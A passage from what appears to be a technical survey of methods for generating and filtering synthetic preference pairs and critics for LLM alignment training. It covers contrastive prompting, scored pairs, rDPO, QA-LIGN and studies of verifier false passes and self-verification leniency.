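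For example, suppose $a_1$ has a log-probability of −80 under the good prompt and −95 under the bad one, so it fits the good prompt better by 15. If $a_2$ has log-probabilities of −90 under the good prompt and −84 under the bad one, it fits the bad prompt better by 6. $R$ is $15-(-6)=21$, which supports the intended label. If the generator had ignored the bad prompt and written two similar answers, $R$ would be close to 0.

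When Liu and colleagues took a positive $R$ to mean that $a_1$ was the better answer, Llama 2-7B agreed with the human labels 79.4 percent of the time and the 13B version 80.4 percent. Both agreed more often than the 70B model did when asked directly. Larger scores were also more reliable. On one set of safety prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answer from the good prompt in 35 percent of pairs with scores between 0 and 10 and in 80 percent of pairs with scores above 30.

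The score works only on the generator's own text. On answers from an existing data set, the small models' agreement with people fell to between 51 and 54 percent, close to guessing. The method therefore cannot replace a separate critic that judges another model's answers. A developer with access to the generator's probabilities can still use it as a first filter that needs little compute.

Liu and colleagues also put the score into the training loss. In the notation of the DPO loss, with $\tilde R$ as the score limited to a fixed range and $\beta_1$ as a constant that sets its influence, their version is:

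$$\text{loss}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w)-s(y_l))-\beta_1\tilde R\big)\Big]$$

Unlike ordinary DPO, this version trains the target model to put a wider gap between the answers when the score is high. In GPT-4's comparisons, the full method beat a version without the score in 30 percent of cases and lost in 17 percent, with the rest tied. Against a version that generated both answers under the same prompt, it won 53 percent and lost 24 percent. The opposed prompts seem to have mattered more here than the score, which suggests that wider contrast helps when the labels are accurate enough.

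### Other recipes for the bad answer

#### A good answer to a different question

A developer can get a worse answer without asking the model to write badly. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a user's request, then change the request slightly and write a good answer to the new version. They used the second answer as the rejected answer to the original request. Because it is fluent and plausible, a judge cannot reject it for poor writing and has to notice that it answers a different request.

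Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train a critic. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, wrote pairs for 20,582 reasoning prompts, and a judge model compared each pair up to 15 times, writing out its reasoning. The researchers kept one judgement that matched the intended label and dropped the pair if none did. They trained Llama 3-70B-Instruct on the results and repeated the process with the improved judge. After five rounds, its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, had risen from 75.4 to 88.3 percent. Training on about 10,000 human-labelled examples gave 85.6 percent. The gain was much smaller on MT-Bench, where agreement with people rose from 77.8 to 78.9 percent.

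The rule for dropping pairs is lenient. If a label is wrong and the judge agrees with it only a quarter of the time, 15 independent attempts would still produce at least one match in about 99 percent of cases. Repeated judgements from one model are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the rule still mainly removes pairs where the judge consistently disagrees with the label.

This recipe also controls only one kind of flaw. In the houseplant example, the changed request might be "How should I market a plant subscription?" A good answer to that could be honest. The pair would then teach the target model to answer the question it was asked, but not to avoid flattery.

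#### A good answer with a chosen flaw

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had a model write one answer and then edit it into a better or worse one. The instructions list aspects of quality, such as relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. To make a worse answer, the model selects a few of these aspects and then rewrites the original to do badly on them. The label is again fixed in advance, but the second answer starts from the first, so more of the content can stay the same.

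The RMBoost researchers used PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, to write pairs for question answering, general requests and summaries, and trained small reward models on them. On question answering, a Gemini-Nano-1 reward model trained only on human data picked the answer people preferred 63.7 percent of the time. Adding RLAIF pairs lowered this to 61.3 percent, adding RLCD pairs raised it slightly to 64.1, and adding RMBoost pairs raised it to 68.0. When the researchers replaced RMBoost's list of aspects with a general request for a good or bad answer, accuracy fell back to 63.7 percent. With some other reward models, RLCD did as well as RMBoost or slightly better. RMBoost also used about 30 percent more tokens.

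Shen and colleagues also tried starting from existing reference answers, so that the model only had to write the worse version. This improved accuracy on two of the three tasks. A developer with a generator and a critic could likewise start from the revision that passes the threshold. For the houseplant plan, the generator might keep the tone and length but replace the mention of the $2 loss on each box with praise for the idea. The two answers would then differ mainly in the flaw that the principle concerns.

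#### A bad answer the target model might actually give

Even a convincing bad answer may teach the target model little if the model would almost never write it, because lowering an already tiny probability gains little. In *Self-Steering Optimization*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found this problem in methods like RLCD. They had a larger model write a good and a bad principle for each prompt, then had the target model answer under each one. In one example, the user wants three similes put in order, and the bad principle is to ignore the request and give a generic response. Answers that follow such a principle can be unpredictable and unlike the target model's usual mistakes.

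Their solution, SSO, trains a copy of the target model to write the data. Under the good principle, the copy learns to prefer the good answer to the bad one. Under the bad principle, it learns to prefer the target model's ordinary answer, written without any principle, to the good answer:

$$\mathcal{L}^-=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^-,y^o,y^+)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x^-,y^o)$$

In this part of the loss, $x^-$ is the prompt with the bad principle, $y^o$ is the ordinary answer and $y^+$ is the good one. The first term is the DPO loss with $y^o$ as the chosen answer. The second term trains the copy to imitate $y^o$, and the researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.1 to keep this term's influence small. The copy then generates new pairs, and its rejected answers stay close to what the target model would normally generate.

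AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge model to compare a model's answers with reference answers. On this test, a version of Llama 3-8B trained only to follow instructions had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.6 percent. Training on answers from opposed principles raised it to 29.5 percent, and SSO raised it to 35.0 percent. When Xiang and colleagues trained the copy towards the deliberately bad answer instead of the ordinary one, the win rate was 31.8 percent. Meta's chat version of the model, which had already gone through preference training, gained less, rising from 20.1 percent to 23.8 percent with opposed principles and 25.6 percent with SSO.

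These tests mainly measure helpfulness and skill. For a principle about values, the method needs a target model whose ordinary answers sometimes break the principle. If the model already gives frank business advice, its ordinary answer about the houseplant plan would be frank too, and the pair would contain no flattery for training to remove. An evaluation of 200 prompts from the SSO data, using GPT-4, found the labels at least as accurate as before, but it does not show how the method would work for a principle about values.

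### Refusals, caricatures and answers that break no rule

The most basic failure is a bad answer that is no worse than the good one. Shen and colleagues measured something close to this by having a model compare the two answers in each finished pair and dropping the pair if the model preferred the one meant to be worse. This removed about 25 percent of RMBoost's pairs but less than 5 percent of the pairs they made with RLCD. They suggest that RLCD pairs are clearer because each changes only one aspect. An edited copy may also be harder to judge because it shares so much with the original.

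The 25 percent includes the checking model's own mistakes, so it is not an exact failure rate. When the researchers skipped the check and kept the pairs it would have discarded, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on question answering and 1.2 on general requests, and did not change on summaries. The training data in this test included human labels, which may have reduced the effect.

Failure was much more common when Lambert and colleagues tried to steer conversations towards breaking a principle. Most of those conversations broke none. The two results are both from 2024 and concern different tasks, so a developer has to measure the failure rate for their own generator and principle. A random sample of 300 answers meant to be bad would give an estimate within about 5 percentage points, not counting mistakes made in checking them.

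A safety-trained chat model may refuse to write the harmful answer, and RLCD's labelling rule would still make the refusal the rejected answer. If the good prompt also produced a refusal, the target model would learn very little from the pair. If the good prompt produced a cautious but partly harmful answer, the pair would train the target model to refuse less. A critic that checks only the chosen answer would miss the refusal in the rejected one. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using pretrained models that had never learned to refuse.

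A safety-trained model is less likely to refuse a request for flattery or a vague answer than a request for dangerous instructions. Liu and colleagues also note that the rejected answer only has to be worse than the chosen one and does not have to be dangerous. A developer can therefore ask for a mild violation of a principle, as long as the critic can still tell the answers apart.

The opposite problem is a bad answer so exaggerated that it becomes a caricature. In Yang and colleagues' example about the insulting claim, the bad answer encourages the user "even though there's absolutely no justification for the claim". Few assistants would say this to a user who wanted help. The pair is labeled correctly, but it gives the target model little practice with the subtler ways an assistant might go along with a harmful plan. *LiteSearch-VL* and SSO both aim to prevent this, the first with rules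 against strawmen and hints of deliberate error, and the second through training.

Asking for increasingly bad answers can also damage the writing. In *Reverse Constitutional AI*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that pushing a model toward worse text led it to overfit the reward and lose coherence. An incoherent rejected answer would make a poor training pair, because the target model could learn to prefer clear sentences without learning anything about the principle.

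## Anyprefer and rDPO: a second model scores the pairs

A request for a bad answer can produce a refusal or a caricature, and a revised answer can still be flawed. A second model can catch some of these failures by scoring the answers before or during training. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces any pair that scores too low. rDPO, from *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (Gallego, 2024), keeps every pair but uses an outside model's scores to change each pair's effect on training. Neither asks for a deliberately bad answer, so they are evidence about scoring and retrying, but not about the whole loop.

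### Anyprefer step by step

For text tasks, Zhou and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model, as the target model and GPT-4o as the judge.

1. The target model writes five answers to a prompt.
2. The judge collects outside information. It can search the web and consult a separate reward model that rates answers. Its instructions tell it to discard anything wrong or unnecessary.
3. The judge analyses the answers and scores each from 1 to 10 for correctness and helpfulness.
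4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected answer.
5. GPT-4o, with a different prompt, scores the pair as a whole from 1 to 10. The rejected answer should be worse in a particular way but stay on the subject. If the chosen answer names Paris as the capital of France, a good rejected answer names London. A remark that France is in Europe would be a poor one.
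6. If the score reaches the threshold, the pair enters the data. Otherwise, the system uses the score to rewrite the instructions for the target model and the judge, then returns to step 1.

The feedback in step 6 changes the instructions, and the target model then writes five new answers instead of correcting an old one. Zhou and colleagues do not give the value of the threshold, a limit on retries or the share of pairs that failed, so it is unknown how much computation the retries add.

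The check in step 5 would suit a loop that uses deliberately bad answers, because its instructions exclude rejected answers that are off-topic or worse in too many ways. But GPT-4o both ranks the answers and approves the pair, so it can accept the same false claim in the chosen answer both times.

The researchers trained the target model on the pairs with DPO, had the improved model write new answers, and repeated the process for three rounds. Their full data set has 58,000 pairs and also covers images, medical scans and robot control.

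### What the tools and retries added

Zhou and colleagues tested versions of the system with some parts removed. The table shows, as percentages, the target model's accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and science questions (ARC-Challenge), and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Source of the preference pairs | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 22.4 | 57.7 | 5.2 |
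| Target model judges its own answers | 23.2 | 56.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o judges, without tools or feedback | 30.1 | 62.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o judges with tools | 37.5 | 63.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o judges with tools and feedback | 38.1 | 64.7 | 19.3 |

Using GPT-4o as a separate judge helped with mathematics and science, but GPT-4o is also far stronger than the target model, so the result does not show that the separation caused the improvement. The tools produced almost all of the gain on AlpacaEval. The researchers removed the web search and the reward model together, so either could be responsible. The reward model seems more likely, because AlpacaEval tests general instruction following and depends less on facts that a search would find.

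Feedback and retries added less than 2 points on every text test. They appear to matter more in robot control, where the success rate for putting a carrot on a plate was 36 percent without tools or feedback, 42 percent with tools and 50 percent with both. Some of this gain may come from extra training, because the full system's figures come from its third round of training, while all eight robot-control figures for the version without tools or feedback match the full system's after one round.

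Partial feedback may be worse than none. On nine measures of image understanding, rewriting only the target model's instructions or only the judge's gave lower scores than rewriting neither. Rewriting both gave the best scores. Many of the differences are small, but they are all in the same direction.

### rDPO: the score enters the loss

rDPO makes its pairs as Hugging Face did, by having a model criticise and revise its own answers. Gallego used Mixtral for this. In the safety experiment, about 18 percent of its revisions failed a safety check by GPT-3.5 Turbo, so ordinary DPO would have trained the target model to prefer some unsafe answers.

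To reduce this problem, an outside model gives the revision a score $r_w$ and the original a score $r_l$. The method converts them into the probability that the revision is better:

$$p=\frac{r_w}{r_w+r_l}$$

This probability then enters the loss. With $g=s(y_w)-s(y_l)$ for the difference between the two answers' shifts, as in the DPO loss, the new loss is:

$$\text{loss}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[p\ln\sigma(\beta g)+(1-p)\ln\sigma(-\beta g)\Big]$$

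When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss. When $p$ is between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta g)=p$, so training on the pair stops widening the gap between the answers once $g$ reaches that target. If the revision scores 9 and the original scores 2, $p$ is 0.82, and with $\beta=0.1$ the target for $g$ is about 15. Scores of 6 and 4 give a target of about 4. If the revision scores 4 and the original scores 6, the target is about −4, and the pair trains the model to prefer the original.

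Gallego also proposes an all-or-nothing version, in which $p$ is 1 if the revision scores higher and 0 otherwise. As written, this rule treats a tie as a win for the original answer, so a pair of equally unsafe answers would train the target model towards the unrevised one. A developer using this version should drop tied pairs.

Gallego compared rDPO with ordinary DPO on three kinds of behaviour:

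- **Safety.** On a scale from 0 to 1, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.04 before training, 0.94 after DPO and 0.98 after rDPO. Another scored 0.03, 0.86 and 0.96.
- **Role-play.** The target model had to remain an honest assistant when a user asked it to adopt a persona. GPT-4 gave the top mark to 76.5 percent of answers after DPO and 82.6 percent after rDPO.
- **Flattery.** Users asked for opinions on arguments that they said they had written or disliked. The share of answers with the top mark for objectivity rose from 17.1 percent before training to 74.2 percent after DPO and 83.1 percent after rDPO. The quality of the feedback to users fell from 4.6 to 4.1 with both methods.

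The role-play result is stronger evidence than the safety result. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored both the training pairs and the final models for safety, so the target model may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo scores highly. Mixtral scored its own role-play pairs, with no input from GPT-4, which suggests that a scoring step can help even without an outside model.

The experiments do not show whether changing a pair's weight is better than discarding it, because Gallego did not run ordinary DPO on only the pairs that passed. The closest evidence is from models trained to imitate revisions, where a method that filtered the revisions before training raised the two safety scores from 0.46 to 0.73 and from 0.40 to 0.63. Simple filtering might therefore have achieved much of rDPO's gain.

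### A threshold for one answer or a margin between two

A developer can require the aligned answer to reach a minimum score or to beat the bad answer by a minimum margin. These rules can accept different pairs, as the invented scores in this table show.

| Aligned answer's score | Bad answer's score | Threshold of 8 | Margin of at least 4 | $p$ in rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | Accept | Accept | 0.82 |
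| 8 | 6 | Accept | Reject | 0.57 |
| 6 | 1 | Reject | Accept | 0.86 |
| 5 | 6 | Reject | Reject | 0.45 |

With deliberately bad answers, a margin alone does little to filter out mediocre aligned answers, because they can easily beat terrible ones. The third row is an example, and rDPO's formula even gives that pair the highest $p$. A threshold alone accepts the second row, where the bad answer is fairly good. A developer can avoid both problems by setting a minimum score for the aligned answer and a maximum score for the bad one.

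The aligned answer's score probably matters more than the bad answer's. In one of the image-understanding tests by Zhou and colleagues, training on the best and worst of five answers gave a result of 69.2. Replacing the worst answer with the middle one lowered the result to 68.5, while replacing the best answer with the middle one lowered it to 66.8.

A very large margin can also be a reason to reject a pair. *G-Zero* (2026) pairs an answer written with a hint against one written without it, and favours pairs in which the hint made only a modest difference. The paper argues that a model quickly satisfies a very easy preference and then learns little more from it.

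Models also score answers less reliably one at a time than together. *The Fellowship of the LLMs* (Arif, Farid and colleagues, 2024) compared six models' judgements with human ones, using a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.25 when it rated each answer in a separate conversation and 0.38 when it rated the answers together. The other five models also did better with the answers together, probably because the standard for a 7 can shift when a model sees each answer separately.

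Separate judgements can also contradict each other. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a judge labelled one answer helpful compliance and the other a justified refusal in 295 of 443 pairs. These labels appear to conflict, because a refusal is hardly justified if the request was safe to fulfil. This combination never occurred when both answers shared one set of labels for the prompt. A critic should therefore decide what the principle requires for a prompt before it scores either answer.

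These results suggest using both kinds of judgement in a loop with a threshold. The critic can score each revision alone until one passes the threshold, then compare that revision once with the bad answer.

### One score or one for each principle

A single overall score can hide a serious violation. An answer that scores 10 for accuracy, 10 for clarity and 4 for safety averages 8, and would pass a threshold of 8. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into 167 questions, grouped into 40 topics. Some are yes-or-no questions about serious violations, and others are answered with a grade from A to F.

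If an answer fails any yes-or-no question in a topic, the whole topic scores −1. Otherwise, the topic takes its lowest grade, on a scale from −1 to 1. The system averages the topics within each principle and combines the three results:

$$r=\min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\ \frac{s_{\text{helpful}}+s_{\text{honest}}+s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right)$$

An answer with 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness would average 0.43, but the formula gives it −0.5, so a high score for helpfulness cannot make up for harm.

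The formula can still hide a single harmlessness violation. If an answer fails on one of ten relevant topics and scores perfectly on the other nine, its harmlessness score is 0.8. A developer who wants every violation to block an answer needs a separate threshold for each topic, like the one Bell and colleagues set for each principle.

Dineen and colleagues used these scores for reinforcement learning, not to make preference pairs. On six safety benchmarks, attacks succeeded against their model 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent for a DPO model trained for the same number of steps and 18.4 percent for one trained for eight times as many steps. Their model also refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of separate scores, because their model also learned from 500 examples of revision and was trained with a different method.

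The detailed scores require a lot of computation. By the researchers' formula, one training update with 16 groups of five answers needs $167\times5\times16=13{,}360$ calls to the judge. A violation that none of the questions covers can also go unpenalized. Because safety-trained models often refused to judge harmful text, the researchers used one that had lost its safety training. A developer should test whether a critic will score the bad answers before building a loop around it.

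### What makes written feedback useful

A generator can use written feedback to see what to change in an answer, rather than just learning from a score that the answer failed. The clearest evidence that the content of feedback matters comes from *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, published in August 2026. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B used different kinds of feedback to revise the same first answers to writing tasks. Before revision, those answers scored an average of 72.33.

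| Feedback given to the generator | Gain after one revision |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every answer | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's feedback on a different answer | 0.55 |
| Feedback from gpt-oss-120B, a larger model without critic training | 1.49 |
| The trained critic's feedback on this answer | 2.78 |

About a third of the best gain came from giving the generator a second attempt without any feedback. A developer who measures only the improvement after revision would wrongly credit the critic with that third.

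The researchers trained the critic by having it write four critiques of each first answer, and the generator revised the answer once using each critique. A judge scored each critique together with its revision, and the critic learned to write more critiques like the higher-scoring ones. Simpler rewards worked less well. Rewarding the critic for critiques that looked good produced a gain of 1.90, and rewarding it for any improvement in the answer produced a gain of 2.11.

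Larger critics wrote feedback that the judge rated more highly, but generators did not reliably follow it better. For a martial-arts story, an 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the generator did most of this. A 32-billion-parameter critic suggested coordinated changes to the symbolism, motives, climax and ending. The judge rated this critique higher, but the generator made only isolated changes. A larger generator produced much better revisions from the same critique.

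This suggests testing a critic with the intended generator before choosing it. The researchers also trained critics with three generators and used each critic to make DPO pairs for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 75.96 with the critic trained for it, 75.08 with one trained for a 4-billion-parameter relative and 74.62 with one trained for a smaller Llama model.

The trained critic's advantage over gpt-oss-120B shrank from 1.29 points in direct revision to 0.55 after DPO. One likely reason is that the researchers kept only pairs in which a judge preferred the revision, which would have removed many of the weaker critic's failures. When the researchers alternated between training the critic and the generator for three rounds, the final score rose to 76.72. In a blind test on 50 prompts, people preferred the model trained with the specialised critic to the one trained with gpt-oss-120B's feedback by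 35 to 7, with 7 ties. These results all concern writing and research reports, not principles about values.

A critic from another model family can give better or worse feedback than a model gives itself. Arif and colleagues had Llama 3.1-8B revise its answers with feedback from Google's Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o preferred the revised answers to the originals 71.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent when Llama gave itself feedback. When Gemma revised its answers, GPT-4o preferred the revisions 47.8 percent of the time with Llama's feedback and 52.6 percent with Gemma's own. Arif and colleagues then built a data set with Llama as the generator and Gemma as the critic, using three rounds of feedback and no threshold. GPT-4o picked the best answer as the chosen one, and the other two became the rejected answers. The researchers did not train a model on these pairs.

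*Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) rewards a critic for objecting only when the answer deserves it. If a trusted scorer gives an answer 0.9 out of 1, the critic receives a reward of 0.1 for objecting and 0.9 for staying silent. The generator can also keep its original answer after an objection. This setup could prevent the needless revisions seen in Constitutional AI, but it requires a trusted scorer, which rarely exists for principles about values.

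### The cost of retrying

An invented example shows how much extra work retries take and which prompts they keep from being discarded. A developer starts with 1,000 prompts and allows three rounds. The critic accepts 50 percent of the first answers, 40 percent of the first revisions and 30 percent of the second revisions.

| Round | Answers scored | Accepted | Left over | Critic calls per accepted answer |
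|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 300 | 90 | 210 | 3.3 |
| Total | 1,800 | 790 | 210 | 2.3 |

The loop takes 1,800 critic calls to produce 790 accepted answers, and it loses 210 prompts. The generator also writes 1,800 aligned answers and revisions. If it writes the bad answers last, it needs only 790 instead of 1,000. Asking each of the 167 questions from *QA-LIGN* in a separate call would raise the total to 300,600 critic calls.

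The lost prompts are probably harder than average. A mixture of 700 easy prompts with a 65 percent chance of passing each round and 300 hard prompts with a 15 percent chance would produce almost the same totals. After three rounds, the developer would have lost about 30 of the easy prompts and 184 of the hard ones. Hard prompts would make up 30 percent of the original set but only about 15 percent of the accepted answers, so the target model would get less training on the cases where the principle is hardest to follow.

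More rounds would recover some of these prompts but take increasing amounts of compute, and each round gives a flawed answer another chance to pass by mistake. Lowering the threshold would keep more hard prompts but train the target model on worse answers. Giving weak pairs less weight limits that damage, but rDPO's formula would not do this reliably, because even a weak aligned answer looks strong when the bad answer is terrible.

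A developer can also set failed cases aside for later. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) trains a generator and a critic together on pairs whose better answer is already known. It stores the pairs that the models misjudge and mixes them with new pairs in later batches. The models keep learning in between, so a later attempt is more likely to succeed. If the generator does not change, the developer would need to give the 210 stored prompts to a stronger generator or to people.

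## The 37-model verification study: which critics catch which errors

A critic that writes good feedback can still accept flawed answers, and how many it accepts depends partly on which model wrote them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this. It uses 37 open models and nine benchmarks to compare how well models check their own answers, answers from related models and answers from other model families. The critics only judged answers right or wrong, so the results can inform the choice of critic and show how often critics accept wrong answers, but they don't cover feedback or revision.

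### How much a critic improves the accepted answers

The benefit of a critic depends on three rates:

- $a$ is the generator's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right.
- $t$ is the critic's true positive rate, the share of right answers that it accepts.
- $f$ is the critic's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. This is the false-pass rate.

Together they give the critic's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right:

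$$\text{precision}=\frac{a\,t}{a\,t+(1-a)\,f}$$

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as this precision minus the generator's accuracy. Suppose a generator is right 60 percent of the time and writes 1,000 answers. A critic that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones passes 540 of the 600 right answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones. Of the 660 accepted answers, 82 percent are right, so the gain is 22 points. The table repeats the calculation for a lower false-pass rate and a weaker generator.

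| Generator's accuracy | False-pass rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 540 | 120 | 82% | 22 points |
| 60% | 10% | 540 | 40 | 93% | 33 points |
| 20% | 30% | 180 | 240 | 43% | 23 points |
| 20% | 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 49 points |

The critic multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by $t/f$, which is 3 at the higher false-pass rate and 9 at the lower one. When the generator is usually wrong, tripling the ratio still leaves more wrong answers than right ones. A developer therefore needs a stricter critic for principles that the generator often fails to follow.

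A critic can have high overall accuracy but zero gain. If the generator is right 90 percent of the time, a critic that accepts every answer is also 90 percent accurate.

#### Why more tries do not help

Suppose the generator writes a new answer whenever the critic rejects one, with the rates in the table's first row. Each try has a 54 percent chance of producing an accepted right answer, a 12 percent chance of producing an accepted wrong one and a 34 percent chance of rejection. Because these chances are the same on every try, 82 percent of accepted answers are right, however many tries it takes. More tries only increase the share of prompts with an accepted answer, from 66 percent after one try to 88 percent after two and 96 percent after three.

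Lu and colleagues tested the formula on all 144 pairings of 12 models, allowing up to ten tries per question. The formula predicts the gain from unlimited sampling, so, as expected, its predictions were closer to the measured gains after ten tries than after three. A developer can therefore estimate the gain by having the critic judge one batch of labelled answers, without running the whole loop.

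The calculation assumes that every prompt is equally hard. Suppose instead that the generator is right 95 percent of the time on half of the prompts and 25 percent of the time on the other half. Its average is still 60 percent, and 82 percent of the answers accepted on the first try are still right. But the prompts that need more tries are mostly the hard ones, and only half of the accepted answers to hard prompts are right. If sampling continues until every prompt has an accepted answer, precision falls to 74 percent.

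A critic's errors can also cluster on particular prompts. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a checker's errors on groups of eight answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave to the same math prompt. The errors were so correlated that eight answers gave only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. If a critic misses a flaw in one answer to a prompt, it is more likely to miss one in the next.

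A higher threshold can reduce false passes, but it also rejects more good answers. If the critic accepted only 60 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, 95 percent of the answers it accepted from the generator with 60 percent accuracy would be right. The average number of tries per accepted answer would rise from 1.5 to 2.6.

### Which models made useful critics

The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. The tasks included school and competition mathematics, exam questions, common sense, Sudoku and logic puzzles. For each answer, the critic read the question, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict, without seeing the correct answer.

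The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of another model in the same family, and largest when it checked those of a different family. Models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. A developer's best model may therefore be a poor critic of its own answers but a good critic of answers from models in other families.

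Post-training for reasoning had a similar effect. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by an average of 35.4 points and made them much better at checking other families' answers, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers.

#### Similar answers and spontaneous checking

Lu and colleagues suspected that critics are more likely to accept answers that resemble their own. They converted the models' solutions into numerical representations and measured how similar each critic's solutions were to each generator's. Critics accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were more similar to their own, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on how predictable the generator's text was to the critic, showed the same pattern. Both measures can reflect wording as well as reasoning, so they do not show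 exactly what influenced the critics' judgments.

The researchers also suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gain so little from checking themselves because they may already do so while answering. The team searched answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any mistakes left after a model has checked its answer are ones it failed to notice, and it is likely to miss them again.

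This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the two families that use such phrases also differ from the others in strength and training. To test it, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without self-checking while it answers, and see whether a separate check is more useful when self-checking is prevented.

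#### Problems with the comparison

Self-checking may add little partly because a strong generator makes few mistakes. If a critic accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted answers is 22 points higher than the generator's own accuracy when the generator is right 60 percent of the time. The gain is only 6 points when the generator is right 90 percent of the time.

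False-pass rates do not have this ceiling, but a strong model's remaining mistakes may occur mostly on hard questions, where they would fool any critic. The averages do not separate this effect from a model's extra leniency towards its own mistakes.

The family labels are also loose, so some "cross-family" pairs were closely related. The "DeepSeek" models are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on output from its R1 model, and Lu and colleagues treated base models and their post-trained versions as separate families. Because similar models caught fewer of each other's mistakes, the advantage of an unrelated critic may be larger than these averages suggest.

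#### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Critics were most useful on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. A Sudoku solution takes work to find, but checking its rows, columns and boxes is easy. Critics helped less with world knowledge and specialised science, because checking those answers takes much the same knowledge as generating them.

One principle can require both kinds of check. In the houseplant example, a critic can confirm by subtraction that each box loses $2. It is harder for the critic to determine whether a sentence flatters the user, because that takes the same ability to judge tone that the generator may have lacked. A developer should therefore expect more false passes on the second kind of check and measure them separately.

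### Extra leniency towards a model's own errors

A model might accept many of its own mistakes because it is a lenient critic in general, or because its mistakes look convincing to any critic. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Verification Mirage*, a study of medical images. They used six small open models that can read images and text, and five sets of questions about, for example, which organ a scan shows or whether it contains a particular finding.

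When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0 percent of the wrong ones on average. Each of the six models then judged the wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. This gave 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers, and every acceptance was a false pass.

They analysed the judgements with a statistical model that, in simplified form, adds up separate influences on the odds of acceptance:

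$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})}=\text{critic}+\text{generator}+\text{dataset}+\text{question}+\text{self}$$

The critic term measures a critic's general leniency, and the generator term measures how convincing a model's mistakes are to all critics. The question and dataset terms account for some questions and datasets being harder to judge. The self term applies only when the critic wrote the answer, so it measures any extra leniency towards the critic's own mistakes.

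All six models showed this extra leniency, which multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong answer by 2.32 to 8.53. A critic that accepts half of comparable wrong answers from other models would therefore accept about 70 to 90 percent of its own. This is stronger evidence than the averages from Lu and colleagues that a model should not check its own answers, although it comes from small models and a single field.

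Models' general preference for their own writing explains part of the effect. In a second test, Jin and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The models favoured their own answers in both groups, but on average the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers. Much of that difference came from Gemma-4, at 26 points. The other five models averaged about 3 points, so it is unclear whether every model has an extra preference specific to its mistakes.

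#### What happens when the verdict becomes feedback

Jin and colleagues also had each model revise its answers for five rounds, using its own verdicts and explanations as feedback. Depending on the question set, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted by the model, and only 1.5 to 5.9 percent ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent because the process also made some right answers wrong.

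Hiding the proposed answer was not enough to fix this. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their first answers, they corrected only 8 percent of their mistakes and gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 76 percent of cases. Developers should therefore not treat a new conversation with the same model as an independent critic.

A more specific check, MirageCheck, worked better. It has the model answer the question again and turns any disagreement between the two answers into a narrow question about the image. The model answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and a final step decides which one the observation supports. On one set of pathology questions, this lowered the share of wrong answers accepted from 73.8 to 32.4 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from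 53.5 to 62.1 percent, where guessing gives 50. On a harder set of expert questions, MirageCheck also accepted fewer wrong answers, but balanced accuracy fell slightly because it rejected more right ones.

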